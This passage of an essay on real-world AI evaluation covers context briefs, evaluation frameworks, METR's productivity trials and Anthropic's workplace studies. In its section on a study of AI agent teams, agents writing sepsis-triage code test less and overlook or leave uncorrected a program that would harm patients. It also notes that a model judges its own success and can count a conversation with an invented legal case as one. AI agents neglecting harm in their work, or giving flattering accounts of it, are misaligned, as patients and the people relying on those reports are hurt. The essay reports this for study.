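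The result is a context brief, a short document that covers the people, their decisions, the constraints on them, the linking mechanisms and whatever is still uncertain. It explains what to measure and why, but evaluators choose the final metrics. It also separates questions that evaluators can answer by testing the system's outputs from those that require watching people use it. Output tests may be enough to learn how the system behaves by itself, but they cannot show whether hurried staff trust it too much.

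Holmes and colleagues illustrate this with an invented rail operator that has 1,000 employees and hires controllers across 20 regions. The controllers' job is safety-critical. The operator plans to use a tool that ranks applicants and includes a chatbot to answer personnel staff's questions about them. Staff have many applications and little time, and they are getting used to trusting the top of the list. Holmes and colleagues suggest that staff may rely too much on the ranking, that the chatbot's summary may influence their view of an applicant, and that the tool may select for the wrong skills, since a controller has to be good at handling disruption.

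An evaluator might divide up the open questions like this:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the tool shortlist people with the skills controllers need? | Test the outputs, using past applications and a list of skills from experienced controllers |
| Does the chatbot describe equally qualified applicants differently? | Test the outputs, using pairs of nearly identical applications |
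| How often do staff override the ranking, and for whom? | Check the logs if they record overrides, and otherwise watch |
| Do staff read the chatbot's summary before the application? | Watch people at work |

The example shows what a brief looks like, but Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot replace evidence from a real deployment. It also doesn't show that the process would reveal anything surprising. The rail operator's concerns are whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff are losing skills, whether liability is shifting to frontline workers, and who benefits and who bears new risks. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) list almost word for word the same questions as ones decision-makers in general might ask. By contrast, nobody in Allegheny County would have written down the unspoken limit on overrides that some staff believed in, and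 it might not have come up in a workshop with managers in the room.

The process also needs decent documents to start from. Holmes and colleagues cite reviews that found AI documentation is often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date.

### CIRCLE, FRAME and TEVV-Athlon

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage evaluation cycle that begins with context specification. Each stage produces a document for the next, and the last stage leads back to a new context brief.

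| Stage | What the team does | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Finds out what matters to people in the setting | Context brief |
| Identify | Chooses methods and designs the tests | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Runs the tests, with people and automatically | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Analyses the results | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Explains the results to those who have to decide | Stakeholder insights brief |
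| Extend | Monitors the system in use | Continuous monitoring plan |

In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas work through the second stage for an imaginary high school whose teachers and parents worry about over-reliance on AI. In one task, students take a grammar quiz from an AI tool, and evaluators look for students who don't object when their right answer is marked wrong. In another, a tester asks the tool to write all of tomorrow's quiz questions "so I don't have to" and records whether it simply complies or suggests checking the result. A developer could run the second task before release without visiting a school.

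The scoring needs more work. Evaluators would turn each question into a yes-or-no item, such as whether the student asked the AI if their answers were right. But Briggs and colleagues point out that asking can either supplement a student's judgment or replace it. A "yes" would cover both, so evaluators would still have to read the conversation to tell which had happened.

FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, aims to do such tests at scale. It plans to have thousands of people work through realistic tasks remotely and report how they used the AI, worked around it or gave up. Evaluators would compare these sessions with scripted chatbot sessions on the same tasks. A "metrics hub" would then turn the results into indicators such as rework and time spent correcting mistakes. To protect confidential data, FRAME recreates a workplace's tasks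 and constraints and recruits suitable people, such as qualified nurses, so it never has to connect to an employer's systems.

That is a sensible way to handle confidentiality, but a recreated workplace contains only the constraints somebody thought to include. NIST's ARIA pilot had a similar weakness. FRAME could reproduce the hospital's batch button and noon target, but someone would first have to notice that doctors were signing for patients they had never met. FRAME would work best as a follow-up to fieldwork, to check whether a known mechanism also appears among hundreds of other users.

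In August 2026 NIST published a draft with a similar purpose, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation designs its own assessment, in which a set of "Events" and "Tools" produces data on "Blocks", the parts of whatever it wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

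Both frameworks start from what someone needs to know, and neither has a standard set of tests that every system must pass. TEVV-Athlon starts with the organisation's objectives, while CIRCLE starts with the people closest to the deployment, including some who don't use the AI. If a hospital's objective is to free beds, assessors working from that objective could conclude that the tool works well without ever contacting a family doctor. CIRCLE also has a separate stage for monitoring.

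Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being good when people treat it as a target. The hospital could easily make this mistake if it responds to the study by requiring doctors to open every summary. They may open each one and close it again, so the logs would show 100% of summaries opened while the number of errors going out might hardly change.

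### Evidence that these methods improve decisions

There is very little evidence that context briefs reduce harm or lead developers to make more changes. A good test would compare similar deployments with and without a brief, but neither Holmes and colleagues nor Schwartz and colleagues report such a comparison. FRAME's white paper describes what the project intends to measure and gives no results. Schwartz and colleagues also say that their approach is slower and more expensive than running scripted tests, so it needs to lead to better decisions to justify the extra time and money.

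The same people wrote many of these publications, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent publications would be. Reva Schwartz is an author of the context specification paper, the CIRCLE paper and the FRAME white paper, and works at Civitaas Insights, which manages FRAME. FRAME charges organisations for trials and detailed results, though its rules bar sponsors from influencing methods or publication.

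Official standards have the same problem. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) says there is no formal or shared way to measure whether developing AI standards helps innovation or trust. Lane suggests writing down how a standard should lead to its goal and then comparing those it affects with a similar group it does not affect. The same design would work for context briefs. A developer with 20 product teams could give briefs to ten chosen at random and later count how many of the problems customers reported had already turned up in each team's tests.

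Real cases offer some encouragement that field observations can change a system or its rollout. At Penda, what staff saw in the clinics led to faster software. Legara and colleagues describe two school projects in the Philippines where facts about the institution affected how widely a system was used. Their framework for judging an institution's readiness can lead to a refusal, a limited pilot or a wider rollout. The tool that estimates children's measurements from photographs had reached about a dozen schools. Expanding it depended partly on whether qualified staff were available to see the children it flagged, a problem that improving the model would not solve. But Legara and colleagues developed their framework from these two projects, so the projects cannot also be used to test it.

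### Bringing responsibility into a test before release

Fieldwork sometimes suggests a cause that a developer can test outside a workplace. One example is diffusion of responsibility, where everyone assumes somebody else has checked. This can also affect teams of AI agents.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on records for another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. According to the instructions, treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least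 $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager split it among eight coders, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one point and five points with two less capable models.

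To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to try out the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the models, agents working alone scored 24 points higher than agents in teams. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the advantage fell to four points. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for them.

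The researchers then reorganised the teams. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap with the single agent, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points over the ordinary team, but worked unevenly on two of the five models. A written safety specification from the project manager raised it by 15 points. Combining the safety lead and the specification raised it by 32 points, and was the only arrangement that reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level.

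On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Having both a safety lead and a specification was again the most reliable arrangement, though Opus 4.6 still fell eight points short. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on this task. A developer therefore cannot test a team on one job and assume it will be as safe on another.

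The sepsis score counts only the cases a program catches, so a program that treated everyone would score perfectly. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, and a hospital with few beds might not want that much caution. All the models were Claude models, made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

Even so, the study shows how a developer can turn a fact about an organisation into a test condition. The developer of the hospital's tool could build a version in which several agents prepare each summary, and test it with and without one agent responsible for the whole text. The results are also relevant to offices where staff have one agent review another's work, since review was among the measures that failed. They don't show that naming a responsible doctor would help on a ward. That doctor might not have time for the job, and a researcher would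 have to visit the ward to find out.

### Deciding who should act

A finding should go first to whoever can prevent the harm in the most workplaces. This is often the developer, even when an employer's rule contributed. Some problems need action from more than one party, including lawmakers and regulators.

| Finding | Developer | Deployer | Lawmaker or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors sign batches of summaries unread (invented) | Remove the batch button and set a stricter limit on omissions | Send each summary to the doctor who treated the patient | Require a way for family doctors to report mistakes |
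| Axon's tool deleted the AI's first draft of police reports | Keep the draft by default | Turn on the setting that keeps it | Require departments to keep it, as California does |
| Face recognition returned names from a blurred picture of half a face | Reject the picture | Require independent evidence before an arrest | Require police to disclose the search |
| Child-welfare staff feared that managers were counting their overrides | Probably nothing | State in writing that there is no limit | Ask how staff can challenge a score |

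If a report gives everyone the same recommendation, each recipient may leave it to the others. It is better to name one person or office for each change and agree on a date to check on it.

### Getting a finding to the developer

An engineer will want to reproduce a field finding, so the report should give the product's version and settings, what the person was trying to do, how often the problem occurred and under what conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for formal assessments. That record also covers who has authority over the final decision, which data and other systems affect the result, and what the assessors left out.

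Confidentiality may prevent a researcher from sharing the summary that best demonstrates a fault, for instance if it contains a patient's medical history. The researcher can instead write a fictional record with the same features, run it through the tool and send it to the developer if the same error appears. Writing to a public body also needs care. NIST, for example, warned that it might release comments on its draft and asked people to leave out proprietary information.

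The finding may also have to go through another company to reach the model's developer. The hospital in the example deals with a software company, which deals with the developer. The developer sees, at most, a request for a summary and the reply. It doesn't see the batch button or know whether anyone read the text. The software company knows about the button but may not want to tell its supplier, or its other customers, that doctors misuse it.

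Information from developers often doesn't reach workplaces either. Kalkar and colleagues say that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Organisations that use those models need evaluations in their own settings but rarely get the information they need from developers to do them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to models before release. These evaluators may learn a great deal about a model but still won't know what happens on a hospital ward.

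Several American states have begun to regulate independent evaluators. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official recognition as evaluators, but it doesn't require anyone to use them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, focused on catastrophic risks, and a bill in Congress would require assessments of such developers for the same kind of risks every six months. Neither would cover a hospital's faulty summaries. Connecticut's pilot, which lets the state choose up to five organisations to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards, might have more scope to cover them.

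Kalkar and colleagues want independent evaluation to cover particular uses as well as models. The same model might need independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts e-mails. The argument makes sense, though Schwartz and Waters, who co-wrote the paper, would have more work if lawmakers accepted it.

Europe's AI Act requires conformity assessments, which Legara and colleagues say partly overlap with their own questions about an institution's readiness. Before the first visit, a researcher working in Europe should ask the deployer's lawyers which duties currently apply to the system and whether any would require the deployer to report the study's findings.

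A contract can fill some of the gaps. The hospital could require the software company to accept field findings, reply within a fixed time and pass faults in the model on to its developer. It could also reserve the right to share fictional test cases with other hospitals that use the tool. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the researcher should raise these terms while it is still choosing a product.

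## Keeping pace with model releases

A hospital can require fault reporting in its contract, but a report is of little use to a developer that has replaced the model several times since the researcher's last visit. How serious this problem is depends on which stages of a study take the most time.

### A field study on the release calendar

Suppose a researcher first writes to employers on 1 June 2025, ten days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Getting access takes six months, about as long as it took for the school project in the Philippines. The researcher then spends two months on fieldwork and three on analysis. Another four months pass while employers check the draft and a journal reviews it, so the results appear on 1 September 2026.

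The release dates below come from Anthropic's release notes and from published lists such as systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* and *7 milestones in the Claude timeline for 2026*.

| Stage | Months | Claude models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Access | June to November 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Haiku 4.5 (15 October), Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
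| Fieldwork | December 2025 and January 2026 | None |
| Analysis | February to April 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April) |
| Publication | May to August 2026 | Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 with Mythos 5 (9 June), Opus 5 (24 July) |

That makes at least 11 launches in 15 months, seven of them after the fieldwork ended. Fable 5.1, which came out between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, might be a twelfth. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in the last ten days of September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

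The fieldwork takes only two of the 15 months, and in this case would have fallen between releases. A researcher who briefed Anthropic on 31 January would have been describing people's work with its newest model. Kawakami and colleagues finished their visits to the Allegheny County office within two weeks in July 2021, but their paper came out the next year. The best way to speed up a study is therefore to arrange access in advance and brief the developer on the findings before the paper is ready.

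Many employers also change models much more slowly than developers release them. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model seven years after its release, and researchers studying AI tools for chest scans in the NHS had to stop before most hospitals had switched the tools on. The pace of releases matters most for products such as chatbots and coding tools, where the supplier can change the model for every customer overnight.

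### A slowdown that did not last

From February to June 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Its result became well known but was outdated within a year.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting big jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

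Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But the returning programmers' result is very different from the first trial's. A rough calculation from the intervals for those two results gives about a 2% chance of a difference that big if the effect of AI had not changed.

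METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than these figures, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, since they did other work while they waited.

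*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, but that figure depends on guesses about work nobody measured.

METR decided to change the design. It is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, giving every participant the same fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. The last option would stop programmers from holding back tasks but would probably make more of them refuse to join.

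A contextual inquiry avoids part of this difficulty because the researcher watches people work and doesn't have to take the tool away. But to know whether harm has increased, the researcher still needs figures from before the system arrived. Once nearly everyone in an occupation uses AI, those figures will be old, and other things will have changed since.

The pace has probably increased since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly the company is improving its models, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the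 acceleration. At twice the old rate, models improve as much during a 15-month study as they used to in 30 months.

The estimate is based on benchmark scores. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that nobody knows how well the estimate applies to more complicated work. An accounts department won't necessarily change twice as fast just because the model it uses does.

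METR's assessment also shows how quickly a study can be done when a company grants access. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and published a week after they finished. In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A researcher who accepts the same terms from an employer should at least keep the right, as METR did, to say how much is missing.

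### Short visits

Designers have been looking for ways to shorten fieldwork since the 1990s. After studying air traffic controllers at length, Hughes, King, Rodden and Andersen described several lighter uses of ethnography, the close study of people in their own surroundings, in *Moving Out from the Control Room* (1994). In one of these, "quick and dirty" ethnography, a fieldworker makes a brief visit to give designers a general but informed picture of the work, and accepts from the start that the picture will leave out a lot.

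*Rapid Ethnography* (Millen, 2000) suggests ways to get more from a short visit. Researchers narrow the question before they arrive and rely on a few well-chosen informants, particularly people who move between groups. Several researchers observe at once, then use software to analyse their notes together.

At the hospital with the AI-written discharge summaries, two researchers might spend three days watching only how doctors sign them. They could ask a ward clerk, who deals with every doctor, when and where to watch. They would very likely find the batch button and the noon target, but probably not think of the family doctors, who fall outside the question.

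Two cases suggest that short visits can find important mechanisms. Kawakami and colleagues needed about 37.5 hours to learn that some child-welfare staff believed in an unspoken limit on overrides. Penda's staff discovered within a month that AI Consult was too slow when many clinical officers used it at once. But both teams knew where to look, and Penda's team worked there. A newcomer who spends three days on the wrong question could easily produce a clear account of something unimportant.

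### Interviews by AI and analysis of logs

In December 2025 Anthropic launched Anthropic Interviewer, which uses a Claude model to conduct interviews, and first used it with 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the company invited its users to talk to the interviewer during one week later that month, and that people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages. A team of human interviewers could not have covered that many countries and languages in a week.

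The interviewer learns only what people tell it. In the first set of interviews, 65% of the professionals described AI's main role as helping them with their work and 35% as doing it for them. Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations showed a nearly even split. The two samples contained different people, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is consistent with the case of the call screener in Allegheny County who underestimated the score's influence. More interviews would not correct that kind of mistake. The interviews also leave out people who never use the product, such as the patient whose record it summarises.

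Usage logs solve the first of these problems. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, lets the company's staff study conversations without reading them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, a model names and describes each group, and Clio discards groups that come from too few people. Staff see the remaining groups and can tell, for instance, how many conversations concern tax forms.

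Anthropic (2026) reported in January 2026 on conversations from the previous November, including how complex the tasks were, how much freedom people gave Claude and how often it succeeded. Although this was quick, Opus 4.5 had come out between the conversations and the report. By June the company could follow usage hour by hour.

Anthropic said it introduced the interviewer partly because its logs covered only conversations with Claude, not what people did with the answers. An officer's quota, the colleague who has to sort out the result and the family whose case it affects are all outside the conversation. Claude also estimates from the transcript whether it succeeded, so if a lawyer thanks it and discovers the next morning that it invented a case, the conversation would probably still count as a success.

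Logs are still a good way to decide which workplaces to visit. If two hospitals send similar requests for summaries but one hardly ever asks for a correction, its staff may be getting better summaries or may not be reading them. A researcher on site could find out which in a few days.

### "Working with AI"

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, came out on 23 November and draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 of the company's American business customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that the interviews were face to face and anonymous, and that the work took a few months. The customers included AI start-ups, century-old firms, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. The researchers chose them for variety and did not try to make the sample representative of the economy.

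*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies it covers said they were hiring less because of AI. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the tools. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

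The number of layoffs is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account, adds that five companies had dismissed people who firmly resisted AI and nine had cut contracts with outside firms for work such as programming, customer service and legal work. One financial company dropped more than 100 contractors abroad.

Neely worries about where experienced staff will come from. One company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query the database with AI, but juniors had learned what to question by writing those queries. A law firm in the study partly addressed this problem by having junior lawyers, who no longer write certain documents from scratch, go through the AI's drafts with senior lawyers.

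Employers received most of the benefit. Among the uses where people said what the company had gained, 55% increased its output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited the staff, nearly always by relieving them of dull work, and 1% gave them more time off. Some staff had noticed this and kept quiet about the time they saved. One executive complained that employees wanted to spend ten hours a week walking the dog, so they would not say how much time AI saved them.

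AI also gave managers new ways to monitor employees. Some supervisors began the day with an AI-written report on each employee's workload and error rate, and could immediately ask why someone had slowed down in a given hour. An engineering executive said that both your boss and your boss's AI agent now had to understand your work. This monitoring could affect safety as well as morale, because time spent on a careful check looks like a slow hour unless the report also counts the mistakes the check prevented.

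One person's use of AI could make more work for colleagues. Staff used the phrase "Claude grenade" for a long AI-written document that someone produces in seconds and leaves others to make sense of. In one case, an employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. Another company's chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. The sender's conversation with Claude might look like a complete success in a usage log, because the extra work falls on someone outside the conversation.

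A manufacturer, by contrast, avoided a problem by dropping the idea of translating its product's interface into ten languages. AI could easily do the translation, but the company had nobody to help customers in those languages.

One case for contextual inquiry is a company that introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. The company hoped the agent would double each reviewer's output, and it cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers have considered offering gift cards to speed up the slower ones. Before they do, someone should sit with a few fast and slow reviewers and watch them work. The fast reviewers may have learned where the agent is reliable, or they may have stopped reading the documents, in which case the gift cards would encourage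 the others to stop reading too.

The 66 interviews covered 58 companies, so at least 50 companies had only one interview. At those companies, there was no second interview against which to check a manager's account of how staff used AI, or a clerk's account of what managers intended. Interviewees also judged for themselves how valuable each use was. Anthropic found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's jobs. That may well be true, but someone who has spent a year reorganising a department has good reason to call the result valuable.

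All 58 companies are Anthropic customers, so even if two-thirds of them are hiring less, the share among all American employers could be much lower. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that in October outside researchers questioned the motives behind the company's study of its own staff, which came out shortly before an expected stock-market listing. The passages on monitoring and "Claude grenades" are easier to trust because they don't help sell the product. The finding that there were few layoffs is more convenient for a company whose products people fear will take their jobs, so it would be good to have independent confirmation.

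### Which findings go out of date

Some of the evidence fits the idea that only findings about the model, such as its speed and error rate, go stale, while findings about incentives, staffing and accountability last. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown was out of date within months. The old sepsis model's accuracy did not carry over to the new version, but its tendency to do worse where patients were sicker apparently did.

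Some incentives last much longer than any product. In 1991 a junior consultant told Orlikowski that putting knowledge into a shared Lotus Notes database meant losing power. In the 2026 interviews, a law-firm assistant called Mark said two partners had asked how he got such good letters out of AI. He would not tell anyone, because his method gave him an advantage over his colleagues. Two cases chosen for their similarity are weak evidence, but both people worked where knowing something others didn't was a way to get ahead, and better software doesn't change that. Hochstein finds a similar continuity in early-1980s research on automation, whose main idea was that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing it.

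Staffing can change quickly. Since March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, the share of entry-level people among Anthropic's new technical staff has fallen from nearly 30% to 9%. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company's hiring managers were also giving more weight to autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise. Agents' working hours were growing so fast that a study of who checked what there in January would have been out of date by the summer, even if the model had stayed the same. Rules can change even faster. An old finding that nobody could compare the AI's drafts with final reports no longer held everywhere once Axon let police departments keep the first draft and California required them to.

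People's habits also change in response to the model. In the discharge-summary example, halving the model's error rate cut the serious errors sent out each week from 13.6 to 6.8, if doctors kept reading 40% of the summaries. But doctors who find fewer errors may read less. If they read only 10%, 9.2 serious errors go out each week, and if the hospital is also pleased enough to use the tool for twice as many patients, the number rises to 18.4. The better model would then have caused more harm than the old one, while a researcher who assumed that reading habits would stay the same would have predicted the reverse.

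Findings about mechanisms hold up better than numbers, both over time and between sites. Numbers about either the software or the staff go out of date, so it makes sense to record with each finding what would make it outdated and how someone could check.

| Finding | What could make it out of date | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Readers catch 80% of serious errors | A new version that makes different mistakes | Give a few readers summaries with known errors |
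| Doctors sign unread when they don't know the patient | A change in who signs, or in the signing screen | Ask the ward, then look at a week of logs |
| Staff answer alerts when a second nurse is on duty | Fewer nurses, or many more alerts | Read the rota and count the alerts |
| Staff hide the time that AI saves because they expect more work | A believable promise that they can keep some of it | Private interviews |

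A developer can run the first check before releasing the new version. The researcher can do the others with a phone call or a short visit, if the employer is still willing to cooperate.

### Standing panels

The most reliable way to keep that contact is a standing panel, a group of workplaces that agree to let researchers return. The researchers negotiate access and confidentiality once, so they would not spend six months arranging access after each new release. They also know how each workplace operated before the new model arrived.

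METR's two trials show why it helps to go back to the same people. Compared with the first trial's result, the returning programmers' times improved far more than the new recruits' did. A researcher who had drawn a completely new sample would have seen a much smaller change and could not have told how much of it came from choosing different people. Panels can shrink between rounds, though, and only ten of the original 16 programmers took part in the second trial.

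Suppose the harm rate varies between sites with variance σ², and the correlation between a site's rates on two visits is ρ. If researchers visit the same n sites twice, the variance of the estimated average change is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If they visit n different sites the second time, it is 2σ²/n. With a correlation of 0.8, visiting the same eight sites twice measures change as precisely as visiting 40 sites the first time and 40 different sites the second.

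Returning to a panel of workplaces does not reveal problems that none of them has. If a problem affects a tenth of workplaces, eight randomly chosen sites have a 57% chance of including at least one with the problem, however often researchers return. Adding eight more randomly chosen sites raises the chance to 81%. One-off studies at new sites are therefore better for discovering unfamiliar problems, though a panel is better for seeing whether known problems get worse.

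A panel can also change the workplaces in it. Doctors who expect a researcher every three months may read more summaries, and a hospital that fixes each problem the researchers report will gradually stop resembling hospitals outside the panel. Replacing two of the eight sites every round would help with this and bring in new kinds of workplace. Sites that stop using the product should stay in the panel for at least one more visit, since their reasons for stopping may be its most useful finding.

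Between August 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic launched a model about every five weeks, which is too often for anyone to visit eight workplaces for each release. It would be more practical to phone each site once a month, ask whether its software, staffing or rules have changed, and visit only the sites where something has changed.

Anthropic runs a survey that partly resembles this. In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and reported first results from the survey, which it launched in April to ask people how AI was changing their work. Repeated surveys can show that more people feel hurried, but someone would still have to visit to find out what they had stopped checking. An independent body would be better than a developer at running a panel, because it could keep following a workplace that switched to a competitor's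 model.
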